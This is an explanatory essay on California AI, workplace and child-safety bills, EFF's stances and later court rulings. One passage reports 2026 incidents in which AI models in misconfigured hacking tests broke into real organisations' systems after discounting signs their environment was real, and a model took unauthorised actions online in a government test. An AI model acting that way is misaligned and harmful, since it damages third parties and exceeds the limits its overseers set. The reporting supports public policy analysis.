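Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly overlapped with EFF's. Like EFF, he preferred to regulate actual risks, and he complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he also thought smaller models might be just as dangerous, so a rule for only the most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

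A year later Newsom signed S.B. 53, Wiener's second attempt. The California Governor's Office (2025) called it "commonsense guardrails" and said it built on a report Newsom had commissioned. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it still singles out large models, and it reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its duties are much lighter than those in the bill he vetoed.

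According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must follow the plan, but the law sets no standard for the plan's contents. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

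S.B. 53 also includes a plan for CalCompute. If the legislature provides the money, a consortium must design the computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027. The law does not require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. EFF therefore got a first step toward the part of S.B. 1047 it had supported, without some of the rules it had criticised.

Events in 2026 tested whether "speculative" was the right word. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the live systems of three real organisations. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model must find secret information on another machine. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured.

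By September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The research group METR agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

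These cases show that an AI model can attack real organisations without anyone intending it to, so a law about AI systems that commit cyberattacks on their own no longer addresses a speculative event. But the damage was far below the $500 million in S.B. 1047, and nothing in these cases resembles machines taking over the world. The models had also been given hacking tasks and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. EFF's objection now looks weak for autonomous hacking, though the cases provide little evidence about engineered pathogens or human extinction.

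These break-ins also expose a gap in S.B. 53. Under the text that the committee analysed in September 2025, developers would probably not have had to report break-ins like these. A loss of control counted as a reportable incident only if it caused death or injury. Other harm counted only if it resulted from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model counted only outside tests designed to elicit it. The June version of S.B. 1047 was broader, covering failures of a developer's controls that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

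### AI at work

S.B. 7 of 2025 was closer to what EFF had been asking for. It would have required employers to tell workers and applicants before using an automated decision system on them, and again after using one to make a decision. Workers could have requested the data behind a decision to discipline, fire or deactivate them, which means cutting a driver or courier off from an app. Employers could not have relied on software alone to make such a decision. The bill would also have banned employers from using software to infer traits such as a worker's race or religion, or to punish workers for exercising their legal rights.

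In her 2025 recap for EFF, Tsukayama described all this as "greater transparency", which undersells the bill. She wrote that Newsom vetoed it "in response to concerns from companies including Uber and Lyft". He gave other reasons in his veto letter, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji's summary. He called the notice requirements "unfocused" and the restrictions "overly broad", and he wanted lawmakers to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions worked before passing a law.

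Tsukayama offered no evidence that the companies' concerns caused the veto, but she may still be right. Both companies rely on drivers they can deactivate, and a governor has little reason to name lobbyists in a veto letter.

In 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI at work, A.B. 1883 and S.B. 947. S.B. 947 took over S.B. 7's nickname, the No Robo Bosses Act. CalMatters headlined its October report *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. His veto of S.B. 7 evidently didn't mean he would refuse all regulation of AI at work. EFF had said in December 2025 that it would keep working with unions on the subject.

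### AI laws missing from the 2025 recap

Botero counted seven AI bills that Newsom signed in 2025. Tsukayama named only one AI law, S.B. 524. The most surprising omission is S.B. 53, because EFF had given the bill's predecessor two paragraphs the year before. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists EFF as neither a supporter nor an opponent, although it lists Oakland Privacy, EFF's partner on A.B. 1337, as a supporter. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. EFF may have been neutral or put its effort elsewhere.

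Tsukayama also left out S.B. 243, which covers companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to for company. It requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is not human if users could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. For users they know are minors, operators must also give a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and take reasonable steps to block sexually explicit material.

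It is unclear whether EFF took a position on S.B. 243, and its usual principles give it reasons both to support the law and to oppose it. The law has a private right of action, which EFF had sought without success for its own privacy bills. But it restricts the content software may give minors, and EFF has often opposed child safety laws that limit speech.

EFF opposed A.B. 412, the AI transparency bill that stalled in 2025. The bill would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they used for training. Lawmakers took it up again the next year. In June, Mullin (2026) argued in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that developers still had no practical way to comply.

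## Why did EFF oppose bills on child safety and election deepfakes?

EFF thinks that when a law can punish platforms for what their users post, or for letting minors in, platforms will protect themselves by removing lawful posts and collecting more data about everyone. At least part of this argument appears in each of EFF's recaps from 2022 to 2025.

If a law fines a platform for leaving up an illegal post but not for deleting a legal one, the platform will delete when in doubt, because it can't review millions of posts carefully. A law about minors creates a different problem, because a site can't tell which users are minors without checking the adults too. The site may ask for an identity document or scan a face, and it then holds records that could leak and that connect a person's name to what they read. EFF usually called these bills well-intentioned but recommended broad data privacy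 laws instead.

EFF also made two legal claims. The first rests on the First Amendment, which protects people's right to speak and to receive information against government restriction. Courts presume that a law targeting speech for its content is unconstitutional unless the state proves that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The second claim rests on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that gives online services partial immunity from lawsuits over what their users post. It overrides conflicting state laws.

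### Child safety laws from 2022 to 2024

In 2022, the legislature unanimously passed A.B. 2273, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, had carried EFF's preferred privacy bill in 2019 and also wrote A.B. 1394, A.B. 1043 and A.B. 1856, discussed below. The law covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, and its stated purpose is to protect children's privacy, safety and well-being. It required businesses to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to children, limit how they use children's data, and avoid "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. Businesses also had to estimate the ages of young users or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. Intentional violations carry penalties of up to $7,500 per child.

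EFF said that A.B. 2273 violated the First Amendment. In its all-states recap, EFF also objected to vague wording, such as a duty to act in the "best interests of children" when the law counts 17-year-olds as children. It feared that companies would make all users verify their ages. The law lets a business skip estimating ages if it treats everyone like a child, but the business would then have to give up data about adults, which many companies would be reluctant to do.

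NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. A federal judge blocked the whole law twice, and both times the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted most of the block. In 2024 the court kept the block on the duty to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, because it thought that duty probably violated the First Amendment.

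The second appeal ended on 12 March 2026 with an opinion by Judge Smith (2026), *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. NetChoice had asked the court to strike down rules for every business, not just for particular companies, so it had to show what the rules would do across all the services they cover. It had not shown this, so the court lifted the block on the age estimation rule. The court kept the block on the rules about data use and dark patterns because they didn't make clear what businesses may not do. Many of the other provisions took effect on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *April 3 Update* (2026).

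Ariel Fox Johnson, who advises the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called this and a similar ruling "an important shift". In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026), she noted that the court largely rejected NetChoice's challenges. But the court did not hold that age estimation is constitutional, so a company with better evidence could still win. EFF's complaint about vague wording held up well.

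A.B. 587, also from 2022, required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Supporters wanted the public to see how platforms apply their own rules. EFF thought the law violated the First Amendment. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that these reporting requirements probably did. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

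A.B. 1394 of 2023 requires social media companies to let people report sexual abuse images that show them as minors, and to block those images. It also lets victims sue platforms that knowingly facilitate the commercial sexual exploitation of children. In letters quoted in Tsukayama's recap, EFF opposed the bill and compared it with FOSTA, a 2018 federal law that made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. EFF said FOSTA had also affected harm reduction advice and arguments for decriminalising prostitution. It feared that platforms would respond to A.B. 1394 by removing advice on preventing exploitation, or support groups for victims.

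FOSTA is good evidence that fear of liability can lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Within days of Congress passing it, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section and said it could not take the risk. The comparison fits A.B. 1394 less well because the bill's reporting rules concern images that are illegal to possess, so a cautious platform has less lawful material to remove by mistake. The danger EFF described comes mostly from the lawsuits over facilitating exploitation.

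In 2024 EFF helped oppose A.B. 3080, which would have pushed pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The bill's author, Assemblymember Juan Alanis, wanted to keep children off these sites. EFF objected that the bill did not clearly define sexually explicit content, so young people, especially LGBTQ+ youth, could lose access to legitimate material. That July EFF pointed out that a judge had halted a similar law in Indiana. A.B. 3080 failed, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornographic sites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The ruling took away much of EFF's legal case against such bills, but it did not reduce the risk of data leaks.

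### S.B. 976 and the meaning of a feed

Senator Nancy Skinner's S.B. 976, which Newsom signed in 2024, restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as feeds that choose other users' posts for someone based on information about that person or their device. A company may not show one to a user it knows is a minor unless a parent agrees. It must also offer parents a daily time limit, set to one hour by default. Minors can still search, and they can see posts from creators they have expressly asked for. From 2027, companies must follow the Attorney General's rules for determining who is a minor.

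The legislature cited figures showing that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and more than a third say they use it constantly. It also relied on a US Surgeon General report that raised concerns about sleep, depression and self-harm. Common Sense Media (2025) supported the bill. At a hearing in June 2026, the state gave the example of a girl who passed out after her feed showed her a "blackout challenge" video, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*.

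EFF predicted that S.B. 976 would burden everyone's speech online and give companies a reason to collect more personal data. It also thought that federal law probably overrode the bill. NetChoice sued, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand but blocked a rule that let parents turn off the display of likes. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, the court thought the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. A lower court had already blocked a disclosure requirement and limits on notifications at certain hours.

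Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, with evidence about how their own feeds work. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules. The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to allow as protected expression. Davila agreed in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) that a ban on hate speech expresses a company's values, but he did not think the same of software that predicts what will keep a user watching. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests and wrote that a platform that shows someone cat videos is not telling them that cats are good.

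Davila also rejected the argument that the law violates users' right to receive information, because minors can still search for any post. EFF argued for that right in a September brief to the Ninth Circuit, written with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey (2026) explained in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the brief focused on teenagers' rights, while the case had mostly been about the rights of the companies.

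EFF's argument could succeed even if a feed doesn't express a message from the company, and Davila's answer to it is weak. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and people can't search for one they don't know exists. But S.B. 976 removes only one way of finding posts, and a parent can restore it. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that Davila refused later in August to block the rules during the appeal. He had cautioned that further evidence could change the result.

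### Election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, recording or video, usually made with AI. A.B. 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, required online platforms to block or label deceptive digitally altered content about candidates and elections. A.B. 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, banned people from distributing such material around elections.

The legislature warned in A.B. 2839 that voters would not know which images, audio or video to trust. A convincing fake released just before a vote can also mislead voters before anyone corrects it. EFF accepted that deepfakes could have "scary consequences" in an election year, but it objected to who would be liable. It expected platforms to remove too much content under A.B. 2655 and thought that Section 230 overrode the law. Under A.B. 2839, a newspaper or website could be liable for passing on a deepfake that it had no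 part in making and did not know was fake. EFF thought both laws probably violated the First Amendment.

A federal judge paused A.B. 2839 less than a month after Newsom signed it, and in August 2025 ruled against both it and A.B. 2655. According to Reason Foundation's *Examining California's new tech-related laws*, the judge found that A.B. 2655 conflicted with Section 230 because it effectively tried to make platforms police users' posts, and that A.B. 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted election speech too broadly, especially parody and satire. The legislature passed a narrower deepfake law in 2025, A.B. 621, which lets victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue services that help produce them.

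### EFF's predictions in court

An injunction in the table is a temporary order that blocks a law while a case continues. A judge who grants one thinks the challenger will probably win but has not yet decided the case.

| Law | EFF's prediction in the recap | Injunctions | Final judgment or settlement | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.B. 2273 | Violates the First Amendment | March 2026: appeals court lifted most of the block, but kept it on data use and dark patterns for vagueness. The 2024 First Amendment block on risk assessments remains | None | In part |
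| A.B. 587 | Violates the First Amendment | September 2024: appeals court found the main reporting duties probably unconstitutional | February 2025: state agreed not to enforce those duties | Yes, for those duties |
| S.B. 976 | Federal law probably overrides it, and it raises First Amendment concerns | September 2025: appeals court blocked the rule on likes. August 2026: judge refused to block the feed rules | None | Mostly not, so far |
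| A.B. 2655 | Section 230 overrides it, and it probably violates the First Amendment | None | August 2025: struck down under Section 230 | Yes, on Section 230 |
| A.B. 2839 | Probably violates the First Amendment | October 2024: judge blocked most of it | August 2025: struck down under the First Amendment | Yes |

EFF had the most success opposing laws that told platforms which posts to remove or report on. It has had less success opposing laws about how platforms choose posts for minors or find out who is a minor. EFF warned that these laws would lead companies to collect more data, but this is still untested for S.B. 976, whose age rules don't start until 2027.

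### Age checks in 2025 and 2026

In her 2025 recap, Tsukayama warned of "a troubling years-long trend" of proposals to make every internet user verify their age. She did not name A.B. 1043, a lighter approach that Newsom had signed into law two months earlier. From January 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age. The device then sends apps a signal giving only the child's age bracket, such as under 13. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the signal as "non-identifying".

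Reason Foundation argued that A.B. 1043 protects privacy better than laws that lead companies to collect driver's licences or face scans. Google and Meta backed this approach, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law, as Mithani (2025) noted in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*.

EFF conceded in July 2026 that A.B. 1043 does not require age verification, but still called the law unconstitutional. It expected fines of up to $7,500 per affected child to push companies into verifying ages anyway. That fear seems exaggerated for A.B. 1043 alone. Under the 2025 text, companies that made a good-faith effort to comply were not liable for a wrong age signal, so they had little to gain from demanding documents.

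An earlier version of A.B. 1856, Wicks's follow-up bill, went much further. In May 2026 EFF warned that it would make all browsers and websites ask for users' ages. Lawmakers removed that requirement in July and had already exempted open-source operating systems, whose code anyone may use and change. EFF withdrew its opposition in a letter of 15 July, *A.B. 1856* (EFF, 2026). Newsom signed the narrower bill on 10 September, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1856* (2026).

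On the same day, he signed A.B. 1709, which EFF had fought all year. The original bill would have banned children under 16 from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), which often agrees with EFF on privacy, offered in June to support the bill if lawmakers regulated the platforms' design instead of banning accounts. Amendments then allowed under-16s to have accounts without addictive feeds, autoplaying videos, or other features that the Attorney General may add to the list. Platforms must delete under-16 accounts that still have these features.

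EFF said the amendments changed little, because almost every major platform depends on automated feeds. It also noted that under A.B. 1709 a platform "shall verify the age of a user" and is liable whenever someone under 16 gets through. EFF expected platforms to require identity documents or face scans, and pointed out that face scans have had high error rates across race and gender lines. On the day the bill passed, EFF asked for a veto in *EFF to Governor Newsom* (Alajaji, 2026).

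In September, *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans* (Liu and Alajaji, 2026) called the law a "functional ban" on social media for people under 16. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) describes it as narrower than a complete ban. The law will function as a ban if platforms delete younger users' accounts rather than build accounts without the restricted features. EFF's warning about age verification is much stronger for this law than for A.B. 1043, because this law requires verification outright.

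Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November, relying on the First Amendment and Section 230. Google stressed parents' right to choose, and TikTok said it would have to redesign its service for younger users. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* replied that the companies were mostly repeating arguments Davila had rejected in August.

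A.B. 1709 was one of 12 child safety bills that Newsom signed on 10 September. EFF and students supported two of the others, A.B. 2071 and A.B. 2298, which require that children learn digital literacy.
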